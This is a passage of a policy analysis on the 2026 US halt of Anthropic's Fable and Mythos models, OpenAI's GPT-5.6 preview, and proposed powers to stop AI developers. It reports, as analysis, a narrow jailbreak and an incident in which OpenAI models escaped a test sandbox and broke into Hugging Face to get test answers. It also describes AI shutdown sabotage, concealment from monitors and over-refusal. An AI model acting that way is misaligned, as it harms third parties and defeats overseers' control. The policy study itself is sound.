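
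This concern fits the regulation on military-intelligence users better than the jailbreak does. But Anthropic says officials did not mention Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak, and a source close to the company said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. If Chinese access was an important reason for the order, Anthropic had no chance to respond to that concern that Friday.

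### Anthropic's case

Anthropic set out its objections that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, meaning it unlocked one specific behavior. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. The company argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow flaws, and that withdrawing models because of them would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

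Anthropic also tested whether the jailbreak gave anyone a new ability. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested eight models on the exploit, and all of them could reproduce it, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do with models on the market.

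Anthropic had a large financial interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion has some outside support. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. This is awkward for the government because Kessler told Congress that the order was based on an evaluation of the models' risks, and he named CAISI as the body that does such work for Commerce. He did not say whether CAISI had tested Fable before the order.

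The two sides were partly assessing different risks, since Anthropic measured what this jailbreak had unlocked while officials worried about what the next one might unlock. That worry was reasonable, because Anthropic itself thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. But fixing this flaw didn't make the worry any less valid, and officials still let Fable return once Anthropic had blocked the technique and promised closer cooperation. They must have thought the remaining risk acceptable, at least by then.

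The sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company had at first said it would do nothing because the issue was not real. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the problem. Anthropic did not withdraw the models voluntarily. But it could hardly have built and tested a new safeguard in 90 minutes, so a demand to fix or withdraw Fable on that schedule was in effect a demand to withdraw it. Anthropic's case is weaker for the day before, because Amazon had already told it about the flaw by then.

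### What each party had at stake

Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong reason to describe the flaw as minor and keep its best product on sale. Once the models were offline, it also had reason to settle quickly. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have disrupted the share sale.

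Several officials disliked Anthropic. Sacks had accused it of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and the Pentagon had blacklisted it earlier that year after a contract dispute. An administration official told Axios that some colleagues had wanted to give the company a chance and now regretted it. "They screwed us", the official said. Sacks and a White House official denied that the halt was linked to the Pentagon dispute.

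The halt also hurt the administration, because it contradicted an executive order only ten days old and alarmed allied governments that had come to rely on American AI. An administration that wanted only to hurt Anthropic might have chosen a way that did less damage to its own policy. The stated reason for the halt is therefore less likely to have been a pure pretext, but dislike of the company could still have made officials quicker to believe the worst and less willing to wait.

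Amazon stood to lose from a long shutdown because it was one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplied much of its cloud computing, but it is also a competitor, as the think tank CEPA notes. According to people familiar with Amazon, Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. If that is accurate, he was probably not trying to have Anthropic singled out, and officials acted against only one of the companies he had warned about.

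Less is known about the other companies that called. Outsiders don't have their names, so they cannot tell whether competitors helped bring about the halt. A warning from a bank worried about its own systems would deserve more trust than one from a developer that sells a rival model.

### How the controls ended

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks were at an impasse. On Friday 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic could use it too. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of recipients "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable, the version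 with more safeguards, stayed offline because its customers were the general public.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic described its commitments in more detail:

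- Government partners would get early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. They could test both the models and their safeguards, with help from Anthropic staff.
- The company would investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, tell the government about them, and share the new safeguards it built in response.
- It would set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government testing.
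- It would work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation. Separately, it was drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

Some of these commitments continued work Anthropic was already doing. It had also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passed the blocked requests to an older model. The classifier also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Some users complained that the restored Fable refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

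None of these terms restricts foreign users, although the original order was about them. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) also notes that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the concern about foreign users. Officials probably chose a ban on foreigners because export controls were the quickest power they had. When they ended the halt, they had Anthropic's promise of early access to future models, which the June executive order had asked developers to give voluntarily.

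### The preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, is the closest comparison. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. A source told Axios that the offices did so because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI agreed, and about 20 companies got access on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

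OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) supports the comparison. On one test of the ability to exploit software flaws, the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. But Mythos Preview was the April model, and Anthropic said that Mythos 5 was better at such work than any other model. Officials never defined "Mythos-like", so it is unclear how close GPT-5.6 had to come to qualify.

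CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that the administration had approved the release. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". That may be legally correct, since OpenAI had received a request, not an order, but the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler later told Congress that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

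By 26 June, Anthropic and OpenAI could each offer their strongest model only to a list of approved organizations, and OpenAI's list was shorter. This is good evidence that officials were not simply protecting OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that they would have treated OpenAI the same way on 12 June, because critics had since spent two weeks asking why officials had acted against Anthropic alone.

The burdens were also unequal. OpenAI launched its model publicly 13 days after the preview began, and its existing products stayed on sale. Anthropic had a few hours to withdraw a model its customers were already using, under threat of criminal penalties. Part of the difference comes from timing, since the government cannot delay a release that has already happened. But prior consultation doesn't clearly distinguish the two companies, because Anthropic had also worked with officials before launching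 Fable and says it had their explicit approval.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, with their usual refusals reduced. Without being told to, the models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers, and used exposed login details for accounts on four other services.

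OpenAI tightened its internal controls, shut down the prototype, and brought in outside experts to examine what had happened. Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 3 August, five senators described the break-in alongside the halt on Anthropic and the GPT-5.6 preview. Neither the letter nor OpenAI's updates through 29 July mentioned a government order in response to the break-in, though officials may have acted without announcing it.

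Anthropic lost two products over a flaw that, as far as anyone has shown, had harmed nobody, while OpenAI's models had broken into another company. But an order like the one against Anthropic would not have helped, because the danger arose in OpenAI's own testing and cutting off foreign customers would not have affected that. A more suitable order would have suspended OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability until someone outside the company had checked its containment. OpenAI had already taken the prototype out of use, which reduced the need for an emergency order.

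The incident weakens the government's argument about capability. Officials had treated Fable as dangerous because of what it could do if its safeguards failed. The break-in showed what GPT-5.6 Sol could help do with its safeguards reduced, and Sol was already on public sale by then. If a possible failure of safeguards justified withdrawing Fable, officials should have explained to the public why Sol could stay on sale. They might have answered that the prototype was mostly responsible for the break-in, or that nobody had found a way around the safeguards on the public version of Sol. OpenAI did not say how much each model had contributed.

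### Why the responses differed

Capability explains part of the pattern. Officials did not intervene over GPT-5.5, but they did when OpenAI had a model they considered close to Mythos. Capability does not explain why one company received an order and the other a request, or why officials took no public action over the break-in.

Whether each company cooperated is a better explanation for all three episodes. Anthropic contested the warning, while OpenAI accepted the preview and disclosed the break-in itself. An authority can reasonably save its legal powers for companies that refuse a request. But a company's willingness to cooperate depends partly on how officials ask. OpenAI had spent a month showing them GPT-5.6 and only had to delay a launch, whereas Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw a product. Anthropic also says that officials would not explain the threat.

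Officials may also have confused cooperation with deference. One source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic could not make its models impossible to jailbreak, the solution might be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". A company's attitude is a poor measure of how dangerous its model is. On the evidence so far, hostility probably made officials less patient with Anthropic, but a real security concern also contributed to the halt, and nobody outside the government can say how much each mattered.

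The senators asked the administration how it would ensure consistent treatment of developers with comparable capabilities. For the June halt, the most useful evidence would be a record of any test of Amazon's technique on GPT-5.5 that the government ran before 12 June. If GPT-5.5 did much worse than Fable, there was a relevant difference between the two companies. If nobody ran the test, officials stopped one company's models without checking whether its main competitor's had the same flaw.

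## What powers to stop a single AI developer exist or are proposed?

The Commerce Department used export law to stop Anthropic's models in June 2026 because Congress had never passed a law for halting AI models. The European Union already has such a law, and later in 2026 members of Congress and California's governor proposed others. Five features of these powers affect the risk of favoritism: what triggers them, whether officials can name one firm, whether they must check similar firms, how fast a court can review the decision, and what the public learns.

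| Power | Trigger | Can it name one firm? | Must officials check similar firms? | Court review | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | The European Commission finds action "necessary and appropriate" | Yes | No | EU courts, with no deadline | The Act has no specific duty to publish a request |
| US export-control letter (used in June 2026) | Officials see a national security risk | Yes | No | Very limited | Only what officials or the company disclose |
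| Executive Order 14409 and federal framework (voluntary) | A classified threshold of hacking ability | Yes, model by model | Not under the order; the framework is secret | The order creates no right to sue | The order, but not the threshold or the framework |
| Informal request | None needed | Yes | No | Usually nothing to review | Leaks and company statements |
| AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | A "covered incident" has occurred | Yes | No | Federal appeals court, with no deadline | Users hear of the order; Congress gets a report; company submissions stay secret |
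| California recommendation | An "emergency" | Apparently | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

As far as the public texts show, none of these powers requires officials to compare a developer with others before they act, so an authority could lawfully halt one developer without checking whether its main competitor's model had the same flaw.

### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, it may request that a developer comply with the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

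The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger that comes with the most capable models. Oddly, Article 93 of the Act does not set this condition for a withdrawal, which is a harsher measure. A withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would probably want an evaluation anyway, because EU courts can strike down measures that go further than a risk requires.

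The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. If the same rule had applied to Anthropic on 12 June, officials would have had to wait until 26 June. In urgent cases the Commission can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

The company can also sue, but the measure stays in force during the lawsuit unless the court suspends it. A general principle of EU law requires authorities to treat similar cases alike unless they have an objective reason not to, so a halted developer could argue in court that a competitor with a similar model was not halted. It would need evidence about the competitor's model, however, and perhaps only the competitor and the Commission would have it.

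### The executive order and the secret framework

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), sets up a voluntary process for deciding which models deserve the government's attention, but gives nobody the power to stop a model. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom they choose together with officials. Because the threshold concerns only hacking, it would not cover a model whose only danger was that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

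Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners' early access lasts. The government and a developer could therefore restrict a model to a small group indefinitely. In the closest case so far, OpenAI's restricted preview of GPT-5.6 lasted only 13 days, but officials had not finished the framework by then.

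The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the administration's later actions, including the halt ten days after the order, a "stark contradiction" of this clause. Those actions went against the clause's spirit but probably not its wording, because it limits only what that section authorizes, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, which would include export controls. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue the government for breaking its apparent promise.

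The order left the details to a framework that agencies had to write within 60 days. They finished by 1 August, but the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). In August, officials previewed it for selected technology companies. Most smaller and open-source developers were left out, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

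Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to get a misleading score, and attackers could learn which abilities worry the government most. These reasons don't justify hiding who may take part, how long a review lasts or who makes the final decision. A developer that doesn't know those rules cannot tell whether officials are treating it like its competitors.

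A voluntary process also has limits as a safety measure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria are too narrow. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment with the White House in September on independent audits and internal controls. Having six companies accept the same terms leaves less room for favoritism, but a moral commitment gives officials no legal way to stop a company that breaks it.

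### Requests and threats

Asking a developer to hold back a model is quicker than ordering it to, because officials need no legal basis. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who later said that the administration, before sending the order, had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause its June release. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", and that the company said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

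A developer is more likely to comply with a request if it expects something worse for refusing, and after the halt on Anthropic and Kessler's warning in Congress, developers had reason to expect that. The Center for American Progress argues that the halt was an implicit threat to every future frontier model, which turned the voluntary framework into licensing in all but name. The center is a left-leaning think tank and a harsh critic of the administration, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

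Still, one company's agreement is thin evidence of a licensing system. OpenAI may also have wanted the government's help in testing a risky model.

Informal requests are the hardest of these powers to check for favoritism. A court usually has no order to review, and a company that complies has little reason to complain. Outsiders may never learn whether officials made the same request to a competitor, or whether another developer refused and suffered no consequences. A company that refuses and then receives an export-control letter also has little recourse in court, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the usual standards of court review.

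### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a more formal alternative, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on 23 July. The U.S. House bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems and let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown. In late November the bill was still in committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). He will have more influence in January, when he joins the House Democratic leadership.

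The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing, at the going price of cloud computing in the United States. As computing gets cheaper, developers can use more of it before a system is covered. For example, a system developed with 60 million hours of chip time is covered if an hour costs $2, for a total of $120 million, but not if the price falls to $1 and the total to $60 million.

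A company is covered if it offers such a system to others and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means only the particular system, a company could not be covered on the basis of a new model, which would have no revenue from the previous year. Claude Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026 and so earned nothing in 2025. Under that reading, the government could not halt a frontier model in its first months on the market, when its dangers are least familiar. The bill would make more sense if the phrase included a company's earlier models, but the text is unclear. Under either reading, a new company with little revenue would be exempt, even if its model were just as dangerous.

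The secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The updates would let officials fix the revenue problem and keep up with the technology. But there are so few frontier developers that a small change to a threshold could bring in or leave out a single company. Officials would have to make the change through a general rule, which is at least more visible than a private letter.

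#### What counts as a covered incident

The secretary could issue a shutdown order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down the system.
- Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of one of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
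- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing safety restrictions without authorization and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled setting to find its flaws.

A loss of control counts as a covered incident even if it causes no damage, though an accident that causes $90 million in damage may not qualify on the basis of its cost. An AI agent that switches off a safety check to finish repairing a customer's program faster could qualify, and similar things might happen at every large developer. The secretary "may" issue an order after an incident but never has to, so a broad definition would give officials many incidents to choose from and no duty to treat them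 consistently.

The order would go to "the covered entity at issue", and its requirements would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. Naming one company makes sense when that company's system has caused the problem. But if two developers' models shared a dangerous flaw and only one had had an incident, the bill would let the secretary halt that model but not the other. Selective treatment would then be unavoidable under the bill, although the incident would be a relevant difference between the companies.

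The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but would not need their consent. This is a weaker check than the agreement of three agencies that Gordon and Muller proposed for financial rescues. The bill sets no end date for an order. A company that defied one could face a cost of up to $20 million a day, about 15 times the average daily revenue of a company with $500 million in annual revenue.

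#### Review and secrecy

A halted company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to decide. No reply within that time would count as a refusal. If Anthropic had received such an order on 12 June and asked for reconsideration at the end of the 48 hours, it would have had an answer by 19 June, eleven days before the government actually lifted its controls. But the department that issued the order would have decided the request, and the models would have stayed offline in the meantime.

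The company would also have 60 days after receiving the order to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review it. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. The June halt lasted 18 days, and a full ruling on a similar order might well take longer. Even a late ruling could clarify the law for the next case, and the prospect of one might make officials more careful.

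The disclosure rules would make favoritism harder to detect. Companies would have to report covered incidents to the department within 15 days of learning of them, so officials could compare records from several developers. But nonpublic information in company submissions would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws, so a halted company could not use those laws to find out whether a competitor had reported a similar incident. There are good reasons for the exemption, since a report might reveal a flaw that attackers could use, and companies may be more candid in private.

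Congress would get a report explaining each order, but no report when the secretary decided not to issue an order. Legislators could therefore see why officials halted one company without learning which others they had chosen not to halt. The halted company would have to notify users where practicable, so the order would rarely stay secret.

#### Applying the bill to the summer of 2026

The bill's shutdown power probably would not have applied to either the halt on Anthropic or the break-in at Hugging Face, though its sponsors said that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

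The jailbreak that led to the halt on Anthropic would not by itself have been a covered incident. Officials might argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend, but Amazon's researchers were testing the model, and the bill excludes red-teaming even when someone other than the developer does it. An attack in which criminals used the jailbreak to cause $100 million in damage would have been covered, but the government had announced no such attack.

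In the same press release, Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill's text mentions credible risk only for the gradual responses that companies might have to prepare. Officials could issue an order only after an incident had happened. This would protect developers from halts based on speculation, but would also stop officials from acting on strong evidence of a danger that had not yet led to an incident.

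It is less clear whether the break-in at Hugging Face would count under the bill. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that it began during what OpenAI called "an internal evaluation which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". The bill excludes red-teaming, which it describes as taking place in a controlled environment. The models had left theirs by the time they attacked another company, which is a good argument for counting the break-in itself. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define, and the models broke in to get answers to the test they were still taking.

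One of the two models was also an unreleased prototype, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill targets systems that companies offer to others. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was publicly sold but had earned nothing in 2025. The EU law has a similar gap, because it does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market.

The poor fit may be due to timing, since the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. The bill's other requirements might still have helped in both cases, because companies would need to be able to stop a model quickly or suspend accounts that posed a risk. But the bill does not restrict export controls, so if a case like Fable's came up again, officials who could not meet the bill's conditions could send another letter.

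### California's proposal

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations on 18 November that would let the state order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The same announcement proposes baseline standards and independent testing.

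The announcement leaves open what would count as an emergency under the shutdown power, which official would declare one, and whether there would be a hearing or an appeal. The legislature would have to settle these points. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

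The testing proposal could do more to prevent favoritism than any provision of the shutdown power itself. Independent testers would examine every company's models during training, development and deployment. If they used the same tests, officials would already have comparable results in an emergency and would not have to rely on a company's warning about a competitor's model. A halted developer could also ask why a competitor with a similar score was still operating.

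Congress might take that evidence away. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would as introduced stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. That list doesn't include shutdown orders, so California might keep the power to halt a model but lose much of the information it would need to use that power fairly. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published an outline on 19 November that would instead let states keep stricter laws, but she had not yet released matching bill text.

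## How could a halt on one developer entrench incumbents or punish rivals?

If officials can halt one developer without examining its rivals, those rivals have a reason to encourage a halt. Economists have long studied how companies use government against each other, mostly in older industries such as trucking and oil. Two of their theories help explain how an emergency halt could go wrong.

### Regulatory capture and raising rivals' costs

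People usually trace the idea of regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the firms they oversee, to Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that he never used the phrase. Stigler treated the government's power to compel people as a resource that industries try to obtain. He thought that an industry with enough political influence would usually prefer barriers against new competitors to cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. When he wrote, for example, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new major airline start since its creation in 1938.

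Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from railroads. Limits were stricter where railroads mostly hauled freight over short distances, on which trucks competed best, and looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good. These three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. The result for road quality suggests that officials also cared about damage to the roads, so even Stigler's data show a mix of private and public interests. An anniversary essay in ProMarket says that he overclaimed when he wrote that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation for their own benefit.

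*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a firm can profit by making its competitors' business more expensive. This can raise its profits immediately, even if the competitors survive, whereas a firm that cuts prices to ruin a competitor loses money at first and may never recover it. Suppose a new product standard adds $1 per unit to a large firm's costs and $5 per unit to its smaller rivals' costs. The rivals cut production, and the market price rises by $3. The large firm now earns $2 more on every unit. The strategy is profitable whenever the price rises by more than the large firm's average cost does.

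A halt is an extreme case of raising a rival's costs, because the halted developer cannot sell its product for a time. A competitor may be able to help bring one about by running a few tests and phoning an official. Unlike capture, this doesn't require an official who favors the firm, since an honest official may believe an alarming report. The main risk for the competitor is that officials will halt its own models next.

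### Evidence from a competitor

A competitor can cause an unfair halt with an accurate report. Suppose every frontier model has roughly the same weakness, and one developer looks for it in a rival's model, finds it and tells officials. If officials act only on the reports they receive, they will halt the rival but not the developer that reported it.

Amazon's warning about Anthropic's Fable shows how a report about one developer's model could lead to a halt that benefits its rivals, though Amazon's large investment in Anthropic makes it unlikely that Amazon intended this. Cybersecurity experts later wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same problem, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Fortune (2026) quotes their letter as saying that AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits "at superhuman levels since last year". A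 US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once the issue clearly needed attention. Such tests protect against a false report, but if they cover only the accused model, they cannot show whether other models have the same problem.

The best evidence of abuse would be the report itself, with its date, its sender and a list of the models the sender had tested. Someone could then try the same technique on the sender's own products. Nobody can do this for the companies that called officials in June 2026, because they have not been named. Ignoring competitors' warnings altogether would be a mistake, since few other organizations have the skill and computing power to find such flaws.

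### A threshold that fits one developer

In the early 1930s, according to Stigler, Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, and to 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Serving a second station doesn't make a truck do more damage to the road, but it does let the truck carry freight that would otherwise go by rail, so the rule makes sense only as protection for railroads.

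Officials could favor a firm less obviously through the thresholds they set for AI models. They may know roughly how much computing power or revenue each frontier developer has, or how well its models can hack, and could choose a threshold that only one developer exceeds. The developers just below it would gain. The yearly updates in the AI Kill Switch Act would give officials regular chances to do this.

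A threshold set in good faith can also single out one firm by accident, because the measurements are imprecise. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A METR staff note (2026) puts the usual error at about a factor of two in either direction. Comparisons between models are somewhat more accurate, but the note still says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best. If officials halted every model with a time horizon above 20 hours, and two companies' models scored 19 and 22, they would stop one company because of a difference that may not be real.

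A useful check is to move the threshold by the size of the measurement error and see whether the same firms are still above it. If only one firm is above the original threshold but several are above a slightly lower one, officials need a good reason for choosing the higher threshold. That reason is more credible if they wrote it down before they knew the scores.

### A private warning for one firm and a public order for another

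Suppose two developers have the same flaw in their models. Officials phone the first on Monday, and it quietly fixes the flaw by Thursday, but they send the second a public order to shut down until it has done the same. Both models are safe by the end of the week, but only the second developer has lost sales and frightened its customers.

A halt may help a developer's competitors even after it ends, because customers who fear another one may add a second supplier. After Anthropic's models went offline, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying too heavily on certain models, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. The research firm Gartner told businesses that "unpredictable government interventions" were now an operational risk. The British government began studying what losing access to American models would cost, according to a Financial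 Times report cited in Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

This kind of favoritism needs little more than a friendly relationship and an unrecorded phone call. But a private warning is often the best response to a flaw, and officials may find it easier to warn a firm that has worked closely with them. To judge whether the officials were fair, an investigator would need to know when they first told each developer about the flaw and how long each had to fix it.

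Outsiders can learn little from a developer's public behavior about whether officials asked it to pause. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in August. Nothing in his account suggests that officials asked for the pause, but outsiders would probably have seen the same pause if officials had asked privately.

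### Conditions for getting a model back

During a halt, the developer loses money every day and officials decide when it ends, so officials can ask for things unrelated to the danger. A month before the June halt, Turner Loesel's *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026) made this argument about a proposal for government review before release. Loesel expected the first conditions to be reasonable, such as safeguards against building cyberweapons, but thought a later administration might ask a developer to explain why its model disagreed with federal policy.

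Loesel cites China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended registration to public AI services in 2023. By his account, regulators then withheld approval until models also conformed to "core socialist values". The example shows that a technical review can become political, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen in the United States, where a company can criticize the government publicly and has at least some chance of winning in court.

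The government gains most from such a bargain, though a rival could gain too if officials made the halted firm share its technology or give up a product. The terms that Anthropic accepted in June were mostly about security, so they are not an example of political extortion, but they went well beyond repairing the reported flaw, and the two sides negotiated them in private. Londoño, a Cato Institute analyst who favors light regulation, objects to those private talks in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026). Comparing each condition with the danger officials cited for the halt would reveal the worst cases. It would rule out a promise to change a model's political answers but easily allow a promise to report jailbreaks.

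### Obedience without an order

If developers remember the first halt, officials may not need to issue a second to influence them. Vague standards strengthen the threat of another halt, because a developer that doesn't know what is forbidden will avoid anything that might annoy officials. Londoño complains that the industry has no clear public standard for what makes a model safe.

In June, according to Fortune, a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested to Axios that Anthropic may have inflamed tensions, and helped bring on the controls, by having the security executive Katie Moussouris review Amazon's findings. This is one unnamed person's view, and Fortune also reported that senior White House officials told Politico the controls were a last resort. But if developers believe the source's account, they will avoid outside experts whom officials dislike. The government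 would then hear less independent evidence about whether its halts were justified.

Threats favor firms that already agree with the administration, since they give up little by obeying. Investigators could detect such threats by looking for developers that dropped a lawsuit, withdrew criticism or delayed a model soon after contact with officials. Each of these might have an innocent explanation, so the messages between officials and the developer would be better evidence than the timing.

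### Jobs, shares and contracts

An overseer may also have a personal reason to treat a developer leniently. Another essay in ProMarket (2021) explains that, in Stigler's theory, an industry may reward politicians with jobs after they leave office. Banks with a director from government did better in bailouts, which suggests that such ties can matter. An official who hopes to work for a developer may find its arguments more persuasive, even if he promises it nothing in return.

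These ties are common in AI. Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that every major AI company had hired policy experts from both parties and recent administrations. Anthropic's advisory council included senior former Trump officials, but this did not prevent the halt eight months later. Many people who understand frontier models well enough to judge them have worked for a developer, so an overseer with no industry ties might have to rely on what developers tell it.

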